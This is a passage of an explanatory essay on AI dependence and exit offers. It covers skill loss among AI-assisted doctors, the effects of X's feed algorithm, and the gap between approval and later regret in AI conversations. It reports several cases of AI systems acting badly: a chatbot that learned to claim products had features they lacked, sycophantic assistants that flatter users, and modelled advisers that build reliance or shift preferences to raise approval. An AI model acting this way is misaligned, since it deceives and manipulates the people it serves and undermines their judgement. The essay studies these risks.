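Most of these trials concern skills that people were still learning. The fractions experiment comes closer to measuring a loss, but people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Participants earned the same whether or not their answers were right, so those who had just watched a chatbot do the work may have lacked the motivation to start doing it themselves. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that trials of this kind don't establish durable skill loss.

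How people use the AI seems to matter a lot. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, a second group had a chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than the control group's. Contractor and Reyes found that students who asked AI to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write for them lost theirs. Those students chose how to use it, though, so the keener ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. Still, the trials give good reason to think that AI can stop people from learning when it does the thinking for them. The evidence that it makes experts forget what they already know is much weaker.

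### Free to leave, but worse off

The Polish figures, taken at face value, show what such a loss would do to an exit offer. In the months after the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures when it was switched on. For every 1,000 patients, that gives:

- 284 with adenomas found by doctors who have never used AI routinely
- 253 found by doctors who use AI routinely and have it switched on
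- 224 found by doctors who use AI routinely and have it switched off

Suppose someone offers these doctors the chance to work without AI permanently, at no charge and with no paperwork. They should refuse, at least for now, because accepting would mean missing adenomas in another 29 patients per 1,000. Yet by the same figures, the centres would have done better never to install the AI. So we can't judge from the doctors' refusal whether installing it was a good idea.

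The real numbers are too uncertain to support that verdict on the AI. The gap between 253 and 224 could easily be chance, and other studies find that AI helps. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health service, in which detection improved at every skill level. If that is what usually happens, the doctors would be right to refuse the offer and their hospitals were right to install the system. But the doctors would refuse an exit offer whether or not installing the system was right.

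In the rule used earlier, losing a skill lowers *S* because the person would now get worse results alone, and a free exit doesn't change that. In medicine, worse results would harm patients, so a doctor who would love to work unaided might still feel obliged to refuse the offer.

A refusal like this shows only that the person thinks the AI should keep the job given what they can do now, not whether they are glad to have ended up in that position. Someone who let their childhood language lapse will sensibly choose English for a medical appointment, whether or not they wish they had kept the other language up.

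Lost skill can also distort the results when people accept an offer. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores with AI systematically overestimated their later performance alone. People who judge their ability by their recent work with AI may take a decision back too confidently, decide badly and hand it over again. An observer who saw only the second handover might conclude that they had tried deciding alone and disliked it.

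### When dependence feels like a preference

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose a name for the most troubling version of this, preference inversion. Dependence on AI then feels to the person like something they want. Three conditions must hold together:

1. The person prefers to go on delegating.
2. They can no longer do the task unaided to an adequate standard.
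3. They discount or deny the loss.

Margondai and colleagues regard a preference for AI as mere efficiency unless the second and third conditions are also met. They contrast preference inversion with rational delegation, in which people delegate because the AI has the advantage, and they either could still do the job themselves or accurately recognise what they have given up. A doctor who says "I've got worse at this, and my patients are safer with the AI on" is delegating rationally. A doctor who says "I could do it just as well without, I just like having it on", but would in fact miss far more without it, fits the definition of preference inversion.

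An exit offer tests only the first condition, so both doctors would turn it down. Testing the second requires measuring how well people perform unaided, and testing the third requires asking them to predict their result beforehand. The third condition is the most ambiguous, because "discounts" could describe someone who knows exactly how much skill they have lost and thinks the loss unimportant. Whether that person is making a mistake depends on how much the skill matters, which no test of accuracy can determine.

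Margondai and colleagues also expect unaided performance to hold up through a long period of delegation and then drop sharply past a threshold, with a matching jump in people's reluctance to go without the AI. On an ordinary account of skill decay, performance would instead slip a little with each further stretch of delegation. Margondai and colleagues say that strictly steady decline would refute the threshold.

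Averages could hide the difference between sudden and gradual decline. Suppose three people each perform at 100 until they suddenly fall to 40, the first after one year, the second after two and the third after three. Their average goes from 100 to 80, then 60, then 40, which looks like steady decline even though each person's drop was sudden. Margondai and colleagues therefore insist on repeated unaided tests of the same individuals. The Polish study can't be used for this because it covers only two periods and many of the doctors did too few procedures to be judged individually.

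The way skill declines matters for the timing of exit offers. If it declines steadily, each year's offer becomes a little less attractive, and people get some warning. If there is a threshold, someone could truthfully say for years that they could take the work back whenever they liked, and then find that they couldn't. The threshold is only a hypothesis so far, because the paper is theoretical and nobody has run the long study that would test it.

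### Relearning, and skills nobody misses

People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Psychologists have known this since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the nineteenth century, and Margondai and colleagues accept that it applies to skills lost to AI. But they worry that people may need the skill before they have had time to recover it, as a pilot would if the automation failed during a flight.

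Most everyday decisions involve no such hurry. For the person in the earlier table, handling their own internet bill would once have been worth 100 dollars a year. It would now be worth only 60, while having the agent handle it is worth 80. If they take the bill back and need six months to recover their skill, they lose 10 dollars in that time and then gain 20 a year, so they break even after one year and are ahead from then on. They might refuse an offer based on their current ability but accept one that allows for practice.

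People who give up AI may take a while to feel capable again. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, participants stopped using AI assistants for two weeks. At the end of the break, they felt no more competent or autonomous than the control group. Two weeks later they did, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on each measure. It's unclear what caused the change, because most participants had been free to use AI again by then. These results also measure feelings rather than test performance.

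Many people who have lost a skill don't want it back. Hardly anyone regrets being slow at long division, for example. In one of the letters about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a job less once a tool reliably does it, and attend to something else. They compare this to calculators and autopilot, and think it becomes unsafe only when institutions don't preserve the abilities people need if the tool fails or misleads them.

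Margondai and colleagues argue that AI differs from calculators in three ways. AI can replace the user's judgement, while a calculator replaced only one narrow function. Nobody designed calculators to keep people using them for longer. Calculators also never built up a model of their owner, as personalised AI does.

These differences are real, but they apply to some tasks more than others. An agent that compares broadband prices does a job close to a calculator's, and if it fails, its user overpays for a few months. The calculator comparison is weakest where people have to notice the AI's mistakes. Anthropic reports that the biggest gap between the two groups in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was on debugging, the skill of finding out why code is wrong. A developer who has lost that skill or never learned it will have trouble judging whether AI should keep writing the code.

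### Rumspringa and the right to leave

Preference inversion requires that a person has lost an ability, so it doesn't cover people who never had it. Political philosophers have debated exit offers to such people for decades, often using the example of the Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts cars, mains electricity and much other technology.

At about 16, young Amish people enter Rumspringa, a period of greater freedom before they decide whether to join the church. Some buy cars, drink alcohol and wear ordinary clothes, but many just live at home and socialise with other Amish teenagers. The period ends when they accept baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties, or leave. Those who leave before baptism can generally stay in touch with their families, while those who leave afterwards face excommunication and shunning. They therefore choose when the penalties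 for leaving are lightest, and about 85 to 90 percent join.

Most Amish children finish school after eighth grade, at about 14, so a high rate of staying in the community may not show overwhelming endorsement of it. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school until 16. The state worried that those who later left the community would be unprepared. The court thought their practical training and work habits would serve them well enough. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, wanted to know what the children thought, since one who hoped to become a pianist or an astronaut would need more schooling.

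The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that the state should leave a group alone if its members are free to go and a wider society is willing to take them in. The Amish easily meet this minimal standard, because it doesn't require a group to prepare its members for life outside, and it counts them as free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving.

Susan Moller Okin objected that a right to leave one's group does least for the people who need it most. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less education than boys, marry young and grow up believing that no other life is open to them, all of which can make it harder to leave. She also thought it unfair to make people choose between accepting their treatment and losing everyone they know.

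Steven Mazie applied this argument to Rumspringa in 2005, and doubted that it makes young people's decision to stay a meaningful form of consent. His doubt seems reasonable. A teenager who spends a year driving around and going to parties learns something about the outside world, but little about what it would be like to study engineering or live in a city at 40. Those options are also much harder to reach with only eight years of school.

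Kukathas could accept all of this without changing his mind, because he is mainly asking when a state may interfere. A government might not be justified in forcing Amish teenagers into high school, even if their decision to stay might be only weak evidence that they prefer Amish life to the alternatives. But more than one in ten do leave and make lives elsewhere, so leaving is a real option. Those who stay may also have good reasons, such as a close family, steady work and a faith they believe in.

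Very few people raised outside Amish communities ever join one. If Amish life were plainly better or worse for most people, we would expect many people to move in one direction, but nearly everyone keeps roughly the life they grew up with. This is far from a randomised comparison, because the two groups differ in language, religion and family ties, but it does suggest that upbringing largely explains why 85 to 90 percent of people raised Amish stay.

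### People raised with AI

Someone who grows up with an AI agent that writes their letters, compares their contracts and plans their week may be offered the chance, at 25, to do all of this themselves without penalty. They will probably decline, and they may know less about the alternative than an Amish teenager, who at least sees how non-Amish neighbours live.

The reassuring fact about relearning doesn't apply to people who never learned the skill. If they need two years, rather than six months, to get good at managing a household's contracts from scratch, by the earlier figures they don't break even until the end of the fourth year. Few people would accept that for 20 dollars a year, and those who refused would be right.

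People who grow up with AI can still learn skills themselves. *One Click Away* describes a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of an AI tutor set to coach pupils rather than give answers. The tutor raised maths achievement slightly, by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In colonoscopy, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had first trained with AI later got better results. But PPC Land reports that pupils in China who took up AI scored about 23 percent lower on county-wide exams. Those pupils chose to use AI, and the drop is so large that something else may have caused part of it.

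Schools could give children enough practice at a task to know what it involves before an agent takes it over, much as they still teach arithmetic to children who own calculators. They can't do this for every task, and shouldn't try. Every generation leaves some skills unlearned, and a person who has never shod a horse has not lost autonomy. The strongest candidates for this practice are the skills people need to check an AI's work and those that would take years to learn later.

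No upbringing is neutral, either. Parents who keep AI away from their children are also deciding what those children will find natural at 25. The best available comparison would be to make the same offers to people raised with AI and people raised without it. If each group mostly kept what it was used to, neither group's choice would be much evidence in favor of what it kept. That comparison needs adults who grew up without AI and have kept up the skills in question, a group that gets older and smaller every year.

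## Switching off X's feed algorithm: effects that outlast the exit

On X, formerly Twitter, researchers have compared people who are used to a feed algorithm with people who aren't. In 2023 X gave its users two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In the "For you" tab, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Each day, someone who reads "For you" hands the algorithm many small decisions about what to read next.

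Users could leave the algorithmic feed by opening the other tab, and from January 2023 the website reopened on whichever tab they had used last, according to Fortune (2023). Yet 76 percent of the active users in the experiment described below started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46 percent of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26 percent prefer algorithmic ones, but that among the heaviest users, 44 percent prefer algorithmic feeds and 38 percent chronological ones. Active X users are probably closer to the heaviest users, so many of the 76 percent may have preferred the algorithmic feed, while others were there out of inertia.

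### Two experiments at once

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the algorithm changes people's political opinions. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and returning for a second survey, which 4,965 of them completed.

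The random assignment produced two experiments because participants had started on different feeds. About half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed were assigned to switch to the algorithm, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm were assigned to switch to chronological order. The researchers compared each group of switchers with people who had started on the same feed and were assigned to stay.

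They needed both experiments because there are two very different reasons why leaving might change nothing. Let *e* be the change that the algorithm causes in a person's views, and *p* the share of that change that remains after they leave. On leaving, their views shift by

−(1 − *p*)*e*.

The effect of switching the algorithm off is zero if the algorithm never affected users (*e* = 0), but also if it affected them and the whole effect lasted (*p* = 1). An experiment on leaving can't distinguish these cases, but an experiment on entering can, because it measures *e* directly.

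About 85 percent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, as they had agreed to do. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded the setting, and 89 percent of that group were on their assigned feed.

### Opinions moved in one direction only

| At the end of the seven weeks | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched algorithm on | Started on algorithm, stayed | Started on algorithm, switched it off |
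|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching to the algorithmic feed made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to have Republican priorities, 5.5 points more likely to reject the Trump investigations and 7.4 points less likely to view Zelensky positively. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th.

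Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. On the same index, people who switched it off differed from those who kept it by only 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that they hadn't expected the effects to go so clearly one way.

Chance is unlikely to explain why one experiment found a significant effect and the other did not, even though the entry experiment had only a third as many people as the exit experiment. If leaving undid entering, the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.24, calculated roughly from the published figures. If the algorithm had originally moved its regular users by the same 0.12, more than three-quarters of that change would have had to remain after seven weeks without it.

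In the table, people who switched the algorithm on ended up close to where its regular users already were, another hint that the regular users had gone through the same change earlier.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the two groups of regular users differ. Those who had chosen chronological order were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences they didn't measure. For instance, people who choose to avoid an algorithm may care more about control and react differently when given one.

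Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other one. The estimates were precise and close to zero. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may need much longer than a few weeks to change. But feelings about the other party can move quickly if an intervention targets them. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down people's X feeds for ten days, and the users' feelings towards the other party shifted by two points on a 100-point scale.

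Surveys of individuals may also miss changes in the debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports a simulation in which chronological feeds made the debate less segregated, because people spread their attention more evenly over accounts they already followed.

### The accounts people keep

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. It also raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6 to 17.1 percent, while the share of liberal posts barely changed. People who had switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists.

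A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these choices affect it too. At the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts would have made up 9 percentage points more of the chronological feed for participants who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had never switched to it. Leaving the algorithm would therefore not have restored the feed they started with. In the other experiment, people who did leave the algorithm kept following much the same kinds of accounts as before.

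Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, calls this a ratchet effect in T-invariant's *Social Networks*. The evidence is indirect because the experiment didn't move the same people into the algorithmic feed and out again. Instead, it combines results from people who entered the feed with results from others who left it. Zhuravskaya also says the study can't show how long the effect lasts.

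The feed algorithm's effects could last long after people switch it off if undoing them depends on people unfollowing accounts. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024), in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, tracked about 900,000 followers of accounts that spread health misinformation on Twitter. Only 0.52 percent of these connections ended each month. At that rate, 94 percent would remain after a year.

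New follows probably don't fully explain why the effects last. Among participants who let the researchers see their accounts, switching to the algorithmic feed raised the share who followed any conservative account by only 3.7 points, from 8.0 to 11.7 percent. That is about half the size of the shift in views of Zelensky. Some people may have changed their minds after reading a few posts and kept their new views.

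### The earlier study of Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the best evidence on feed algorithms came from *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), which measured only the effects of leaving an algorithmic feed. During the 2020 US election, the researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Over three months, their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes didn't change significantly.

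Some news coverage treated this as good news for Facebook. The political scientist Kevin Munger objected that even an experiment that large couldn't undo the platform's history. By 2020 many participants had spent years with the algorithm, and the people who wrote posts had spent years adapting to it. In the notation above, the study found that (1 − *p*)*e* was close to zero, but *e* could still be large.

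It is also compatible with an *e* of zero, and the X experiment doesn't settle which is right for Facebook, because the platforms and their algorithms differed. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Deactivation is a more complete exit than a change of feed, because it also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

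The same problem could arise when people take decisions back from an AI agent. Suppose an agent chooses someone's news for three years and signs them up for a dozen newsletters. They then accept an exit offer and choose their own news again, starting with the newsletters already in their inbox. A researcher who found their opinions unchanged two months later might conclude that the agent had never influenced them. To find out whether it had, the researcher would also need to follow people who were just starting to use such an agent and compare them with similar people who weren't.

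People can also refuse the exit offer because the feed has changed their preferences. Someone whose opinions have moved towards those of the accounts in their feed will probably find the feed more agreeable than they would have at first. A chatbot that discusses politics with its users could have a similar effect, even though they don't follow accounts on it.

The exit from X's algorithm has become less complete. In November 2025 X began using its AI model, Grok, to rank the "Following" feed too. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* reports that Musk, who owns X, said people could "still access unfiltered chronological if you want". A writer for PiunikaWeb (2026) looked for that option on an Android phone in February and couldn't find it. Someone who opens "Following" to get away from the algorithm may now be reading another ranked feed, which complicates any law that requires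 platforms to offer a feed without profiling.

### Learning or manipulation

A lasting change isn't necessarily a bad one. Subscribing to a newspaper or going to university often changes people's opinions, and nobody expects those opinions to change back when the subscription or the course ends. Some X users may likewise have been persuaded by accounts that made good points about inflation or the war in Ukraine, in which case the effects lasted because they learned something.

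The experiment can't settle this, because most of its political questions have no correct answer. Whether crime matters more than healthcare depends partly on a person's values. The philosopher Belén Laspra said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the study "does not demonstrate massive manipulation".

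Manipulation usually implies intent, and Zhuravskaya says the data can't separate a deliberate political tilt from an algorithm that promotes whatever keeps people on the site. But an opinion that someone holds because a post was gripping is poorly supported whether or not anybody planned it. A strong reaction to a post also doesn't mean agreement with it. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports that X has driven engagement by making users fight in the replies.

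A more useful test would check whether people become more accurate about questions that do have an answer. Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media* describes an experiment in which researchers assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds. The feed that favoured engaging posts left people worse at judging social norms. Similarly, participants who saw the simulated feeds in *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* came to overestimate how common moralising, emotional political posts were, which is hard to call learning. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) hid politicians' posts from people's X timelines, which made those people less susceptible to misinformation. None of these studies shows that X's algorithm misled people about Ukraine in 2023, but a repeat of the 2023 experiment could include factual questions about the war.

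Another test is whether people keep an opinion once they know where it came from. A researcher could tell participants that their feed had shown them far fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists, then give them a few weeks of ordinary reporting on the same subjects. If they kept their new opinions, that would be some evidence that they had learned from the feed, but not conclusive evidence, since people also defend opinions they acquired for bad reasons.

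A researcher could also reverse the algorithm's slant. If seven weeks of seeing mostly liberal activists moved similar people just as far to the left, their opinions would seem to depend on what the feed contained rather than on which side had better arguments. The X experiment gives some reason to doubt that people are so easily swayed. The algorithm also promoted liberal activists, but participants didn't follow more of them, and Democrats' opinions barely moved. Zhuravskaya attributes this to persuasion working mostly on people who are in doubt. That is consistent with people learning from the feed, but also with people accepting whatever suits what they already half believed.

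Finally, researchers can remove the accounts and see whether people miss them. In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, participants received an incentive to unfollow fiercely partisan accounts on X, which they had always been free to do. They felt more warmly towards the other party than the control group did, and the difference lasted at least six months. They also became more satisfied with their feeds and did not use X any less.

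## Approval now and regret later in conversations with AI

The X users who unfollowed partisan accounts needed an incentive to try it but liked their feeds better afterwards, so how content they seemed depended on when they were asked. People can react the opposite way to advice from AI assistants, approving of it at the time and regretting it later.

Much of the evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for conversations that could leave people less in control of their own lives, and checked how users rate such conversations.

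### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

The study calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the land is poor scrub when it is home to endangered species. It could distort their value judgements by pressing them to rank economic needs above the environment when they wouldn't do so themselves. If they want to save the forest but are short of time and ask the AI to write a public comment, it could distort their actions by misstating their position.

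Losing a skill is not by itself disempowerment in this sense. A person who has forgotten how to find a cheap internet contract is not disempowered as long as the agent picks one that suits them.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did after closing the chat, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. A doctor has this potential over a patient because the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. The potential is actualised only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interests. The researchers inferred actualised disempowerment from signs in the conversations, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

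All the conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels. The study and Anthropic's summary of it give these rates:

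| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but at these rates an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk is concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. Users generally asked for this help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom objected to the answers.

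### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The approval rate was well below average for conversations with signs that they had actually distorted users' value judgements or actions. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the message hadn't really come from them.

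This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used regret as a sign of actualised disempowerment, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs down. The ratings also come from different conversations, so they don't show the same person approving first and regretting it later. People who click these buttons may also differ from other users. The ratings do show that users tend to like the kinds of conversations that some users come to regret.

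Users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them were an exception. They still gave more thumbs up than average, and most kept those beliefs. Some had ended relationships or lost money. A later survey would presumably have found many of them satisfied, so waiting for users to express regret isn't enough to detect harm.

### The same people, asked twice

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked the same people for ratings at two different times. They gave each of 200 participants in an imaginary shopping task a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could learn about the products only from a chatbot. They then decided whether to buy something and rated the service. Buyers next found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

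Half the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings made right after a conversation, and the other half used one trained on ratings made after a simulated outcome. In both cases, another AI supplied the ratings.

| What the chatbot learned from | Rating before the facts (out of 5) | Rating after the facts | Regret rate, based on returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
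| Ratings made with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The task in effect contained two exit offers. Participants could buy nothing for free, and everyone who bought a product had just turned that option down. Buyers could then return the product, and users of the first chatbot, which had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, often did. Participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots before they learned the facts, so an exit offer made at that point would not have revealed the difference.

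Personal advice is harder to check than a television with a published specification, and people often like advice for reasons other than its accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated answers from a sycophantic AI, one that flatters and agrees with its users, about 9 percent higher in quality than answers from a less sycophantic one. They were also 13 percent more likely to say they would use the sycophantic AI again.

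A short trial doesn't seem to solve this, although a trial helped Google users to judge Bing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood may be a good reason to choose an AI for company, but it's a poor reason to choose one for advice on whether to leave a job.

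Flattery isn't the whole explanation, either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people were less satisfied with an AI designed to be objective (3.76) than with an ordinary one (4.41), but they were about as satisfied with the ordinary one as with two sycophantic versions.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations more than an AI that avoided one. This benefit shrank with repeated use, and the AI didn't improve users' psychological or social health. Someone who takes up such an AI might therefore turn down an exit offer in the first week and accept the same offer in the fourth.

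People can also regret handing something over when the result is fine. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* generally rated the agent's work a success but regretted that it had acted without their authorisation. They felt this most strongly about an email they had asked the agent to send but had expected to approve first, though most thought the text adequate or good. A satisfaction score would have missed this regret because it measures satisfaction with the result.

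### Influence that grows with use

Approval can also rise while the answers stay the same. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models how this happens, using the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone, but still wants to go to the same places.

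Let *ε* be the share of the time that a person does what the advice directs instead of what they would have done anyway. After each round of advice it becomes

(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how strongly the message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If *η* is 0.01 and reliance never fades, someone who starts at zero follows the advice about 10 percent of the time after 10 rounds and 63 percent after 100.

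The model assumes that people who defer more also second-guess less, and so give the same answer a higher rating. In its numerical example, approval equals the quality of the answer plus *ε*. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. Building reliance loses 0.1 of approval now and gains 0.01 in every later round. If each round counts 5 percent less than the one before, the gains add up to 0.097 over 14 later rounds and 0.102 over 15. An adviser that maximises approval will therefore give the most helpful answer in conversations of 15 rounds, but build reliance in conversations of 16.

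With no limit on how long the relationship lasts, the same figures imply that the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed it about 47 percent of the time, and then go back to giving its best answers. By then the person would rate an equally good answer 0.47 higher than at the start, because they had been using the adviser for longer. If they decided whether to leave by comparing ratings, they would turn down a new adviser whose answers were better by 0.3.

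Nobody has shown that approval rises with reliance in the way the model describes, or measured how fast it rises. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a detour that there is traffic ahead and picks another road. A sensible person also relies more on an adviser that is repeatedly right. Growing reliance is a reason for doubt mainly when the user has stopped checking the answers, because a worse answer would then get the same approval.

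### Judging from the end

The model holds the person's goals fixed. If those change as well, we have to decide which preferences to judge by. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose using the preferences the person has at the end, a standard they call reflective endorsement. They measure how dissatisfied the person would then be with the whole interaction, compared with alternatives that were readily available. The AI's conduct is acceptable only if this dissatisfaction stays below a set limit. This standard is appealing because people often resent something at the time and are glad of it later, or enjoy it and then regret it.

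But people may judge an interaction with an AI by preferences that the interaction itself produced. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, slightly simplified here. An AI can show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. At first, Bob values a day of these videos at −100. One day of them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values every such day at +100, including the first. He values a day without videos at 0 both before and after this change.

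| Whose preferences count | Three days of videos | Three days left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 |

Once the videos have turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he is delighted with the change, so the videos meet the standard of reflective endorsement. Leaving him alone also meets it, because he keeps his old preferences and has no complaint. If a developer trained the AI to maximise Bob's final verdict, the AI would have a reason to convert him, since converting him scores 300 and leaving him alone scores 0.

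Kanwal and Tran add two rules to reflective endorsement. They would limit how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention, and they would forbid it to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences. Bob's conversion would probably break both rules. But applying them requires judgements that can't be based on Bob's final preferences, such as what the baseline is and how much change is too much. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that deciding which changes are improvements requires further moral commitments.

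We can't settle this from the figures either. Suppose Bob dreads running, an AI coach talks him into it, and after one miserable day he loves it. The table would be identical, and most people would be pleased for him. As Carroll and colleagues point out, changing the story can make the same influence look desirable. The two cases differ in whether Bob came to believe falsehoods and whether he could have seen through the AI's persuasion.

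### Every standpoint has a history

Judging the AI by Bob's original preferences can go wrong. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, that standard would have the AI keep showing him conspiracy videos and pull him back if he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him long after he was miserable.

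A preference is not suspect merely because something caused it. Parents, schools, friends and advertisers also shaped the preferences people start with, sometimes deliberately. Kanwal and Tran note that moral education aims to change what people want, and so do public health campaigns against smoking.

An AI could avoid choosing a standpoint by acting only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI under every set of preferences they could come to have. Carroll and colleagues find this rule very restrictive. In Bob's case, the AI could only leave him alone. The running coach would also have to keep quiet, because the Bob who dreads running would object.

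Setting aside what people want now is also dangerous. Suppose a woman has let an AI plan her week for five years and says she wants to keep it. If her family replies that the AI gave her that wish, nothing she says in its favour can count, and she could prove she was free only by deciding to leave. Any authority that could discount preferences in this way could do so whenever it disliked them. *Who's in Charge?* raises a similar concern that an AI system can disempower users by replacing their values with its own, even if the aim is to help them.

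Part of this conflict disappears if we separate what she may do from what we can infer from her answer. She should be able to keep the agent, whatever made her want to. A researcher can accept this and still doubt that her wish shows she would have agreed five years ago.

### Regret, information and time away

Regret is useful evidence when it appears, but its absence is much weaker evidence. People who have adopted a false belief may never regret it, and those who do regret something may not return to the chat to say so. Regret can also be mistaken. Someone who sends a kind, honest message and gets a cruel reply may wish they hadn't sent it, even though sending it was reasonable.

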